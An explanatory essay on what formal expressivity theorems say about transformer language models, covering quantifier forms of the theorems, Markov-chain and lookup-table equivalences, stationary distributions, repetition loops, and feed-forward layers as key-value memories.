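# What formal expressivity results for transformers show about their computation

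## What does an expressivity theorem about transformers say?

A transformer is the kind of neural network inside nearly all current large language models. Its expressivity is the set of functions, languages or probability distributions that it can produce under some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An expressivity theorem compares this set with what an older and better understood kind of model can do, such as an automaton, a logical formula or a table of stored answers. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, distinguish expressivity from trainability, which is whether training would find the necessary weights. A network cannot learn a function that no setting of its weights computes, and even when suitable weights exist, training may never reach them.

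Several of the theorems can be summarized in one short sentence, such as "a language model is a Markov chain" or "transformers can imitate any n-gram model." How much we can learn from such a sentence about the steps inside a trained network depends on its quantifiers and on what "is" and "imitate" mean.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The vocabulary is the finite list of possible tokens, and T is its size. The context window, K, is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, which is in the millions for some current models. The smallest interesting vocabulary contains only 0 and 1, so T = 2.

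*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation stage by stage. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. At every position, the network multiplies the current vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score position j for position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values. This computation is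 called an attention head, and a layer usually runs several heads in parallel. In a language model, a mask hides later positions from earlier ones, so information flows only from left to right.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the vector already at that position.

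After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into T probabilities. The whole run is called a forward pass. In the idealised model, the same tokens always give the same probabilities. Chance enters when a sampling program draws the next token from them, appends it to the input and runs the network again. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) starts from an informal definition of a language model as a next-token distribution for every possible string so far, with a special token that ends the string. This definition leaves out how the distributions are computed. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole string.

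### The simpler models

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in one of its designated accepting states. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the bit strings with an odd number of 1s. The regular languages are the languages that finite automata recognise.

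Star-free languages are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star, which denotes unlimited repetition. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, give the example of (ab)\*, the language of ab repeated any number of times. Although this expression uses the star, the same language can be described without it, as the set of strings over a and b that do not begin with b, do not end with a and never contain aa or bb. The language (aa)\*, which consists of all strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols, is regular but not star-free.

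An n-gram model predicts the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens, usually using stored counts. The first tokens in a string have too few tokens before them, so implementations usually pad the start with n−1 copies of a beginning marker. A lookup table stores a separate answer for every possible input, so an n-gram model is a lookup table over short histories. A vocabulary of T tokens gives Tⁿ⁻¹ such histories, not counting those that include padding.

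To compare transformers with automata, which accept or reject strings, much of the literature turns transformers into recognisers that do the same, even though language models assign probabilities to strings. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, call this a category error. Their objection has some force, because a recogniser can classify every string correctly by placing accepted strings just above its threshold and rejected ones just below, with hardly any difference in the underlying probabilities.

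### Existence, containment, conversion

Write F(θ, x) for the output of a transformer with weights θ on input x, and let C be some class of simpler models. An existence theorem has the form

∀M ∈ C ∃θ ∀x: F(θ, x) = M(x).

In words, for every model of the simple kind there are transformer weights that reproduce it on every input. Svete and Cotterell proved a theorem of this form for n-gram models, using transformers whose heads put all their attention on one position or a few. One of their constructions imitates a 4-gram model with three heads, one for each of the three preceding tokens. The simple model comes first in the formula, so the prover can pick the weights to suit it. No particular trained network appears in the formula. The theorem leaves open whether training would reach the chosen weights, and whether a trained network that computed the same function would resemble the construction.

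A containment theorem exchanges the first two quantifiers:

∀θ ∃M ∈ C ∀x: F(θ, x) = M(x).

An upper bound shows that a transformer's function lies within a given class, whatever its weights. The result applies to any trained network that meets the theorem's assumptions, but it applies equally to a network with random weights, so it can't show what a network learned in training. It is useful for showing which functions a network cannot compute.

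The claim "transformers can represent n-gram models" is easy to misread. It means that each n-gram model can be represented by some transformer, and it does not imply that every transformer is an n-gram model. When both directions hold for the same class, the result is an exact characterisation. For example, Yang and colleagues proved that idealised transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when each head copies from a single earlier position and the input carries no position information.

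A conversion theorem supplies a procedure R that takes the weights as its input:

∃R ∀θ: R(θ) ∈ C, and ∀x: R(θ)(x) = F(θ, x), and size(R(θ)) ≤ g(size(θ)).

Here g is a bound on how large the rewritten model can become. The proof by Yang and colleagues contains such a procedure. It first decompiles the transformer into a program in B-RASP, a small language whose only data are true-or-false values, one for each position in the string. It then rewrites the program so that each attention score depends on one position instead of two, which can make the program exponentially larger. Finally, it translates the program into a formula of temporal logic, built with operators such as "since" and "until" that relate a position to earlier or later ones. A conversion theorem without a useful g is little better than a containment theorem, although g does not determine how large converted models become in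 practice.

Of the three forms, conversion bears most directly on a given trained model, because someone could in principle run R on that model's weights. The theorem still guarantees only that the outputs of R(θ) match the model's. A proof may show more than this. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline a standard argument that replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits, which keeps the order of the network's steps. Other proofs need not preserve anything between input and output, so one has to read the proof to find out what a particular conversion preserves.

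### One function, three procedures

The equals sign in all three formulas stands for input–output equivalence, which means that two systems give the same output, or the same output probabilities, on every input. Algorithmic equivalence also requires the two systems to reach the output through corresponding intermediate steps. A rule about bits can illustrate the difference. The rule sets the next bit to the parity of the last three, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 otherwise. It can be written as a table with eight rows.

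| Last three bits | Next bit |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 |

With a, b and c for the three bits, oldest first, the same rule is a logical formula:

(a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ b ∧ c).

The parity of three bits is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 or all of them are. A running sum can also compute it by starting at 0, adding the bits one at a time, and keeping only whether the total is odd after each addition.

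On the input 110, the table procedure looks up the row for 110 and returns the 0 stored there. The formula procedure tests four conditions, finds them all false and returns 0. The running sum goes through 1, 0 and 0, and the procedure returns the last value. The three procedures also agree on the other seven inputs, so they compute the same function, but they compute it differently. For example, the running sum produces a partial result after two bits, while the table holds no intermediate results. Even two running sums can differ. Reading 110 from right to left gives 0, 1 and 0, and the first partial result then depends on c instead of a.

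A transformer can implement more than one of these procedures. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into weights, shows that feed-forward layers can compute any true-or-false function of a fixed number of bits exactly. So attention could gather all three bits at one position, and a feed-forward layer could then compute their parity in one step. Alternatively, three successive layers could each fetch one bit and update a partial parity. Both networks would give the same output for every input, so input–output tests could not distinguish them.

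Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier, when they began to write computer programs as theories of the mind. Cognitive scientists distinguish weak equivalence, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from strong equivalence. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* traces the distinction to the work of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. By Buller's definition, two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one has exactly one corresponding state in the other, and if whenever the first procedure moves from one state to another, the second moves between the corresponding states. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* gives the example of computers that add in binary, using operations quite unlike the ones children learn at school, so a machine that gets every sum right does not explain how people add.

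Flanagan and Buller disagree about whether the difference matters when the outputs always agree. Flanagan thought that requiring an explanation to describe the real process was probably too strict. His example was a computer that finishes a calculation by adding 2n − n where a simpler program would add n, and he would have accepted either program as an explanation of the machine. Buller replies that the two programs are incompatible hypotheses about the states the machine goes through, so at most one of them is true of it. Buller seems right for anyone who wants to examine or change the machine's internal states. An engineer who flips the partial sum after two bits will make the running-sum procedure return the wrong answer, but can't do this to the table procedure because it doesn't compute a partial sum.

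We also can't identify the procedure a network uses by choosing the simplest one that fits. Buller cites a 1966 memory experiment by Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then decided whether another digit had been on it. Their reaction times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it. This suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding a match, which is inefficient. A trained network may also use an inefficient procedure.

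Svete and Cotterell call two language models "weakly equivalent" when they give every string the same probability, and *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) uses the term the same way. Despite the word "weakly", the probabilities must match exactly. The definition concerns only inputs and outputs and places no condition on the steps used to compute the probabilities.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

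Each expressivity theorem about transformers applies to a specific idealised version of the architecture, and changing one assumption can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Common choices | Example of what depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax; average-hard (equal shares among the top-scoring positions); unique-hard (one position only) | No unique-hard transformer recognises the strings with an odd number of 1s; some softmax transformers do |
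| Precision | Unlimited; a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length; a constant number of bits | At constant precision, the weights of an even average over a long enough string all round to zero |
| Position information | None; periodic; arbitrary | Periodic position vectors bring (aa)\* within reach of masked hard-attention transformers |
| Masking | None; current and earlier positions; earlier positions only | If positions can also attend to themselves, masked hard-attention transformers without position information lose some star-free languages |
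| Intermediate tokens | None; a limited number; unlimited | With unlimited intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine |
| Input length | Unbounded; at most K | With a maximum length every language is finite |

The row on position information is the easiest to check by hand. To recognise (aa)\*, a network must determine whether the string's length is even. If the position vectors alternate between two values, the vector at the last position contains the answer, whereas without these vectors the network would have to count.

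An expressivity result depends on more than the type of attention. Strobl and colleagues list two findings about whether softmax transformers can handle the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. Hahn proved in 2020 that they cannot, and Chiang and Cholak constructed one in 2022 that does. The findings are compatible because the construction fails at least one of two conditions in Hahn's theorem. The theorem requires the model's predictions to approach the true distribution as strings grow longer, and it assumes a positive constant inside layer normalisation, the step that rescales the vectors between layers.

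Hard attention is the assumption furthest from practice, since real models use softmax. Yang and colleagues defend it as a stepping stone and point out that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. This is a reason to expect the results to carry over to some trained models, but it doesn't prove that they do.

Unbounded length needs a different defence, because every real model has a context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat it as the same useful abstraction that lets a finite automaton read strings of any length, and Strobl and colleagues add that practical limits keep rising. The abstraction is also needed to distinguish language classes. Once inputs have a maximum length, every language is finite, and therefore star-free and recognisable by a large enough table. However, a theorem about ever longer inputs may have no consequence at length 100, or at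 length K, unless its proof also gives explicit numbers. The theorems that turn a language model into a Markov chain or a lookup table instead hold K and T fixed, so there are finitely many possible inputs and someone could, in principle, list them all.

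## Is a language model a Markov chain?

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, the present square and the roll of the die determine the next square, regardless of how the player got there. When the number of states is finite, a single matrix describes the process. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j, so every row adds up to one.

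A language model fits this definition if we count the whole context as its state, but not if we count only the last token, because its next-token probabilities also depend on earlier tokens. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025, a revision of a 2024 paper) takes the whole context as the state. Nardo had already described the same chain in a 2023 blog post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*.

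### The context as the state

The states are all strings of one to K tokens. Each step appends the newly drawn token, and if the string already had K tokens, the oldest one drops out. Write f(u) for the next-token probabilities after the string u. The probability of moving from u to v is then

Q(u, v) = the probability of token a in f(u), if appending a to u (and dropping the oldest token when u has length K) gives v;

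Q(u, v) = 0 otherwise.

There are T + T² + … + Tᴷ = T(Tᴷ − 1)/(T − 1) states. Each string has T possible successors, one for each token, so each row of the matrix has T non-zero entries. The share of non-zero entries in the matrix is therefore T divided by the number of states, or (T − 1)/(Tᴷ − 1).

With T = 2 and K = 3 there are 14 states, few enough to list with their successors.

| Present string | Next string if the model adds 0 | Next string if the model adds 1 |
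|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110 | 111 |
| 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 001 | 010 | 011 |
| 010 | 100 | 101 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 |
| 100 | 000 | 001 |
| 101 | 010 | 011 |
| 110 | 100 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

So 28 of the 196 entries are non-zero. The six short strings lead only to longer ones, so the chain eventually reaches one of the eight full strings and then moves among those eight forever. Nardo estimates that GPT-3, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, has roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ full strings.

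The proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. In the 2024 version, Zekri and colleagues state the result for any network that ends in a softmax. One step of the chain covers an entire forward pass, so the layers, attention heads and intermediate vectors don't appear in it. The result is a conversion theorem, and it converts the model by running it on every possible context and recording the probabilities. This guarantees that the chain gives the same outputs as the model for the same inputs, but it preserves none of the steps in between.

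### A network with a 14×14 matrix

Zekri and colleagues converted a toy network into a Markov chain. They generated 40 bits with the three-bit parity rule and cut them into 37 examples, each with three bits and the bit that follows. They trained a small GPT-style network on these examples, ran it on all 14 strings of one to three bits, and recorded its next-bit probabilities in a 14×14 matrix.

Under the parity rule, 000 leads back to itself, as does 111. The strings 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four cycle from 001 to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001. A sequence that obeys the rule stays in the cycle where it started, so the 37 examples can contain at most four different three-bit strings.

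Zekri and colleagues found the network's long-run behaviour by raising the matrix to the power 100,000, which gives the probabilities after that many steps. The result was almost uniform over the strings that occurred in the training data. We would expect this from a network that follows the cycle of training strings with high probability and makes less certain predictions on other strings.

They then varied the temperature, the number by which the sampling program divides the network's scores before applying the softmax. At temperature 1 the chain settled into its long-run probabilities after about 300 steps, and at temperature 2 after about 30. At temperature 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps.

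The orbits may explain this. A chain that followed the rule perfectly would never leave its orbit, so a chain can move to another orbit only when the sampler draws the less likely bit. If the likelier bit's score is higher by 5, for example, the sampler draws the other bit about once in 13 draws at temperature 2, once in 150 at temperature 1, and once in 72 billion at temperature 0.2.

The matrix describes all of the toy network's outputs, including those for strings that weren't in its training data, but it doesn't show which procedure the network uses to compute the parity.

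### The stationary distribution

A stationary distribution π assigns a probability to each state so that one step of the chain leaves all these probabilities unchanged, that is, πQ = π. If a very large number of copies of the model generate text at the same time, then at stationarity the share of copies whose context is a given string stays constant, even though each copy keeps moving from string to string.

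Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from every prompt. They also bound the speed of the approach. For all n ≥ K,

|(Qⁿ)ᵢⱼ − πⱼ| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where (Qⁿ)ᵢⱼ is the probability of being at string j after n steps from string i, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full string to another in exactly K steps.

The proof uses the fact that K new tokens replace the whole context. If every token always has a positive probability, the model can write any string of K tokens next, whatever the current context, so ε is greater than zero. Each block of K steps then multiplies the difference made by the starting string by at most 1 − 2ε.

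The bound's usefulness depends on the size of ε. There are Tᴷ full strings, and the probabilities of reaching them from a given start add up to one, so the smallest of these probabilities, and therefore ε, is at most T⁻ᴷ. Even in the best case, the right-hand side is roughly exp(−2(n/K − 1)/Tᴷ). This stays close to 1 until n is about K·Tᴷ/2, and since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, a bound that high rules out almost nothing. With GPT-3's T and K, the bound becomes informative only after about 10⁹⁶³¹ tokens.

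This number comes from the bound and can be far larger than the model's true mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs to come close to its stationary distribution. If a model gives every token the same probability, its ε is T⁻ᴷ, the best possible value. Its context is uniformly random after K tokens, so the chain has reached its stationary distribution exactly. With GPT-3's window that takes 2,048 tokens, but the bound still gives 10⁹⁶³¹. In the 14-state case with a fair coin, three tosses are enough, but the bound is 1 after three tosses and still 0.75 after six.

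For a trained model, the mixing time can't be much less than K, since part of a full-length prompt stays in the context until the model has generated K tokens, but it could be far longer. The statistician Cosma Shalizi warns in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) that convergence might be too slow to matter in practice.

Ordinary use also differs from the process in the theorem. The chain keeps generating after the end-of-text token, as it would after any other token, whereas a deployed model stops. If we add a "stopped" state that every context can lead to, the only stationary distribution puts all the probability on that state. The theorem also covers only uninterrupted sampling, but in a conversation the user adds messages to the context.

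### Results that need positive probabilities

A softmax over finite scores gives every token a positive probability. Many sampling programs then remove unlikely tokens. For example, top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a total such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the single most likely token. Only some of the results still hold under these decoding methods.

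| Result | Does it need every token to have positive probability? |
|---|---|
| Generation is a Markov chain on contexts | No |
| The share of non-zero entries is exactly (T − 1)/(Tᴷ − 1) | Yes; otherwise this is an upper limit |
| At least one stationary distribution exists | No; every finite Markov chain has one |
| Only one exists, and every prompt leads to it | The proof needs it; without it, this may fail |
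| The convergence bound, with ε > 0 | Yes |

The stationary distribution isn't always unique. The exact parity rule has four separate orbits, each with its own stationary distribution, so the chain's long-run behavior depends on the starting string. On the two longer orbits, the chain doesn't converge. For example, if it starts at 010, it is at 101 after every odd number of steps and at 010 after every even number.

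Chen and Wang (2026) found in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that something similar can happen in real models. They repeated sentences and short snippets up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and computed the probability that each model would continue the repetition. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only candidate left, so if that token continues the repetition, the model must choose it. Depending on the test, this was the case at every position in the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the repeated passages. It never happened with pure sampling, which removes no candidates.

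These tests are finite, so they don't prove that any loop would last forever. But if two different loops did last forever after filling the context window, each would have its own stationary distribution, and the prompt could determine which one the model ended up in. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't extend to a common way of running language models.

### Does the stationary distribution explain loops?

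Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they run out of tokens. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zekri and colleagues suggest that reaching the stationary distribution should send a model into a deterministic loop. In the 2024 version, they interpreted the same distribution as a proxy for the model's understanding of language. Both versions use the same chain and theorem, which don't establish either interpretation.

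A model can reach its stationary distribution without getting stuck in a loop. The fair-coin model does so after three tosses and keeps producing random bits. If a model's stationary distribution gives most of its probability to repetitive strings, most of its text in the long run will be repetitive, but this is because its transition probabilities make it unlikely to leave those strings, not because it has reached stationarity.

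The effect of temperature also counts against the explanation. In the toy experiment, a higher temperature made the chain converge faster, so if convergence caused loops, raising the temperature should make loops start sooner. But *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that researchers have long associated repetitive text with low temperatures. Zekri and colleagues also link the incoherent text at high temperatures to faster convergence. That incoherence also has a simpler explanation, since a high temperature flattens the next-token probabilities from the first token on, long before the chain could converge.

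Loops can also start before the context window is full. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that while the context is growing, the chain never returns to an earlier state, so a loop in the recent tokens is not yet a loop in the chain. These shorter contexts all have probability zero under the stationary distribution.

The chain is still useful for studying loops if we look at the transition probabilities instead. Nardo's simplest example is a context of 2,048 zeros. The model gives almost all the probability to another zero, and after the oldest zero drops out, the context is the same as before. A context that repeats "the dog and" cycles through three strings in the same way. In both cases, the chain stays in the loop because the probability of leaving is small at every step.

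Farid measured this probability in twelve GPT-2 loops. At low temperatures, its logarithm fell linearly with inverse temperature. The slope was 1.05 to 1.12 times the score gap between the repeating token and the highest-scoring alternative, close to the predicted ratio of 1. The gap widened as a loop went on, then levelled off.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that in some loops, the most likely alternative to the repeating token has a probability of only about one in a million. If that alternative were the only way out and had the same probability at every step, the loop would last about a million tokens on average. A chain that takes this long to leave a small group of states mixes slowly, so a persistent loop suggests that the model is still far from its stationary distribution, unless such loops already dominate that distribution.

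Because the number of possible contexts is finite, a model that decodes greedily and never stops must eventually loop. Each context has only one successor under greedy decoding, so once the model returns to a full context it has already visited, it repeats itself exactly from then on. But this argument only guarantees a repeat within about Tᴷ steps, which is far too late to explain the loops people observe.

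### The "just a Markov chain" argument

People sometimes use the equivalence to argue that language models can't do anything very interesting. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A language model generating text is a Markov chain.
2. Markov text generators, the old programs that produce amusing nonsense from word counts, are Markov chains.
3. Markov text generators only recombine short runs of words from their training text.
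4. So a language model only recombines short runs of words from its training text.

The first premise is true if the state is the whole context. The second is also true, and the third fairly describes the simplest such programs. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because two Markov chains can have almost nothing else in common. To make the argument valid, we would have to add the false premise that every Markov chain only recombines short runs of words from a training text.

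The argument is weaker than it sounds because it uses "Markov chain" in two senses. In the first premise, the term means any process whose next state depends only on its present state, which here can be thousands or millions of tokens long. In the conclusion, it means a table of counts over the last few words. "Markov assumption" often has this narrower sense in language modelling. For example, *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) uses it for the approximation behind n-gram models.

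The two meanings are easy to confuse because they are formally close. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that an n-gram model is also a Markov chain on contexts, with the same rule of appending a token and dropping the oldest. A language model with a window of K tokens is therefore, strictly speaking, an n-gram model with n = K + 1. This does not imply that n is small or that the probabilities come from counts.

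A language model's transition probabilities could not come from counts alone. Zekri and colleagues compare the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in GPT-3's training data with the roughly 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries in its transition matrix. Almost every row belongs to a context that never occurred in training, for which a plain table of counts provides no probabilities. The network still computes them. The dispute is about how it does so and how good the resulting probabilities are, and the Markov property doesn't settle either question.

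Direct evidence also shows that trained models use more than the last few tokens. Chen and Wang found that the probability of continuing a repeated passage rises with the number of copies in the context. A table based on only the last four tokens would give the same probabilities in the second copy as in the twentieth, because those four tokens are the same in both. Whether a short-range table comes close to a trained model on much ordinary text is a separate empirical question.

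### Why the usual rebuttal fails

A language model with attention is still a Markov chain if its state is the whole context, because every token that attention can reach is in the context. A common objection is that attention lets the model use tokens from far back, while a Markov chain has only its present state, but this confuses earlier tokens with earlier states. The blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* concludes from the definitions that GPT-style models have a memory of one step if the states are strings, and of K steps if the states are single tokens.

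The network's internal vectors are no reason to deny that a language model is a Markov chain, even though they are continuous and much richer than a list of tokens. The network computes them from the tokens in the context, so once we know the context, they add no information about the next token. (Some implementations keep old vectors after the tokens behind them have dropped out of the window. The state then has to include those vectors, but with a finite number of bits the process is still a finite Markov chain.) A model that learns from examples in a prompt can also be a Markov chain. With fixed weights, the same context always gives the same probabilities, and adding examples to the prompt only changes the state.

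So the first premise should stand, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would apply to any program that runs on finite memory, makes some random choices and gets no outside input. If the program's state is the full contents of its memory, including its place in the code, then the next state depends only on the present state and the random choice, so the program is a Markov chain. One example is a chess engine that plays against itself and breaks ties at random. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 38 billion possible states, far more than GPT-3's chain, and nobody concludes that it can only produce word salad because its programs can be described as Markov chains.

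Shalizi has no doubt that language models are finite-order Markov models, and is impressed by them for that reason. People have long experimented with Markov models of language, and as far as Shalizi knows, none of the earlier ones came close to what current ones can do.

The fixed window imposes one restriction, which Shalizi illustrates with the "even process". A machine with two states, A and B, tosses a coin in state A. If the coin lands heads, the machine writes 0 and stays in A. If it lands tails, the machine writes 1 and moves to B, where it always writes another 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length. Predicting the next symbol requires knowing whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A model with a window of K symbols can compute this if the window contains a 0, but not if it contains only 1s, so no such model reproduces the process exactly.

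With a fair coin and an even K, the chance that a window contains only 1s is 2^(−K/2). For K = 1,000 this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the best possible chain would almost never go wrong. But its matrix needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows to cover all full contexts of 1,000 bits, while the two-state machine remembers a single bit.

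## Is a transformer a lookup table?

The transition matrix of a language model is a lookup table with one row for each context, and each row lists the probability of every possible next token. So a transformer with a fixed window is equivalent to a lookup table in the sense that both give the same output for every input. But the same is true of every deterministic program whose inputs have a maximum length, and most such programs don't store their answers.

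### Every bounded program has a table

The method we used to convert the language model into a Markov chain works for any deterministic program with finitely many possible inputs. We run the program on each input and write down the output.

A pocket calculator that multiplies two eight-digit numbers uses a small circuit to compute each product on request. Storing every product in a table instead would take about 10¹⁶ rows. The calculator uses computation to save memory, whereas *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way to use memory to minimize computation.

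Under a mild assumption, a lookup table can also describe a person's side of a conversation. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before the first is convinced that the second is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible history of their conversation and the second person's next action after each. If the history determines the action, this table describes the second person's whole side of the conversation, and a finite automaton could reproduce it. Having a table therefore doesn't distinguish transformers from calculators or from people.

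### How many rows the table has

When the vocabulary is large, a table for all contexts of one to K tokens has only slightly more than Tᴷ rows.

| Vocabulary | Longest context | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 50,257 (GPT-3) | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| 50,257 | 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 50,257 | 26 | 1.7 × 10¹²² |
| 50,257 | 2,048 (GPT-3's window) | about 10⁹⁶²⁸ |
| 200,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10 to the power of 5,301,030 |

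The last row uses sizes in the range of recent models. The base-10 logarithm of 200,000 is 5.30103, and multiplying it by a million gives the exponent of 10, so the number of rows in the lookup table has about 5.3 million digits. Printing that number at 3,000 digits a page would take almost 1,800 pages.

The table becomes physically impossible long before this. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. With GPT-3's vocabulary, there are more than 10¹²² possible contexts of up to 26 tokens, or about one sentence.

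### What the weights can hold

A counting argument shows that the weights can't contain the table in some compressed form either, unless the table is a very special one. Suppose a network has P parameters of b bits each. There are 2^(Pb) ways to set these bits, and each setting gives one function, so the network can realise at most 2^(Pb) functions. Now consider the simplest kind of table, which stores a single next token in each row. With R rows there are T^R such tables, so the share of them that the network can realise is at most

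2^(Pb) / T^R = 2^(Pb − R·log₂T).

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Specifying an arbitrary table that gives a next token for every possible input would take about 10⁹⁶²⁹ bits, so almost none of the possible tables correspond to any setting of the weights.

The same reasoning limits how many answers the weights can fix independently of one another. Suppose the weights can be set to produce any assignment of next tokens to m contexts. There are T^m assignments and at most 2^(Pb) settings of the weights, so m is at most Pb/log₂T. For GPT-3, this is about 180 billion contexts. The bound allows a separate answer for every two-token context, but not for every three-token context. It is also less than half the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in GPT-3's training data, so the weights could not have memorised all those tokens if they had been random. Real text is more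 predictable, so a network can store more of it in the same space.

The table would remain far too large even without the rows of gibberish that nobody will ever type, which make up almost all of it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 philosophy paper, Ned Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. GPT-3's window holds roughly 75 such sentences, which would give 10¹¹²⁵ contexts, or about 10¹⁵⁰ if only a hundred sentences could sensibly follow any given one.

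A network of this size therefore computes most of its answers from parts that it also uses for other inputs, but that doesn't mean these shared parts amount to reasoning. A network that predicts "the" after every context also uses the same parts for every row. An n-gram model with a small n uses one stored row for all contexts that end in the same few tokens. A nearest-neighbour program stores some examples and answers a new input by copying the answer to the most similar one. All three give an answer for every row of the full table without storing the whole table, and none of them does anything we would call reasoning.

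The argument also doesn't work when the table is small. The toy network has 14 contexts, so there are only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible tables of single bits. As far as counting shows, a network with more than 14 bits of weights could realise all of them.

### Small tables inside the network

A network that can't contain the full table may still contain many small ones. The feed-forward part of a layer is the obvious place to look, because its formula resembles a lookup. Leaving out constant terms, we can write it as

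FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ,

where x is the vector at one position and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each vector k acts as a key. The better it matches x, the more of the corresponding value v the layer adds to its output.

Geva and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the feed-forward layer's formula is almost the same as that of an earlier design, the neural memory, which differs only in using softmax for f. They conjectured that each key picks out a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. According to *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), they found that keys do detect specific patterns and that values represent distributions over the vocabulary.

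Evidence that a feed-forward layer works as a lookup table has to come from what its keys respond to, because the formula also describes a layer with random weights. The lookup is also looser than in an ordinary table, which returns the contents of one matching row. In a feed-forward layer, many keys can match to different degrees, and the layer adds up their values. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million keys across its 96 layers, so each key has to serve an enormous number of contexts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still calls knowledge retrieval only "one interpretation" of these layers.

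A matrix can also hold a table in a stricter sense. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that stores the probabilities π(u|v) of token u following token v:

W = the sum, over all pairs of tokens u and v, of log π(u|v) · w(u) e(v)ᵀ.

Here e(v) is the input vector of v and w(u) is the output vector of u. The input vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of two different ones is close to zero. Multiplying W by e(v) therefore removes nearly everything except the terms for v. What remains encodes the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow v, so this single matrix multiplication looks up v's row in a bigram table.

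Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, provides more direct evidence. Researchers traced how it completes "36+59=" using features, which are patterns of internal activity that they label by the inputs that activate them. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

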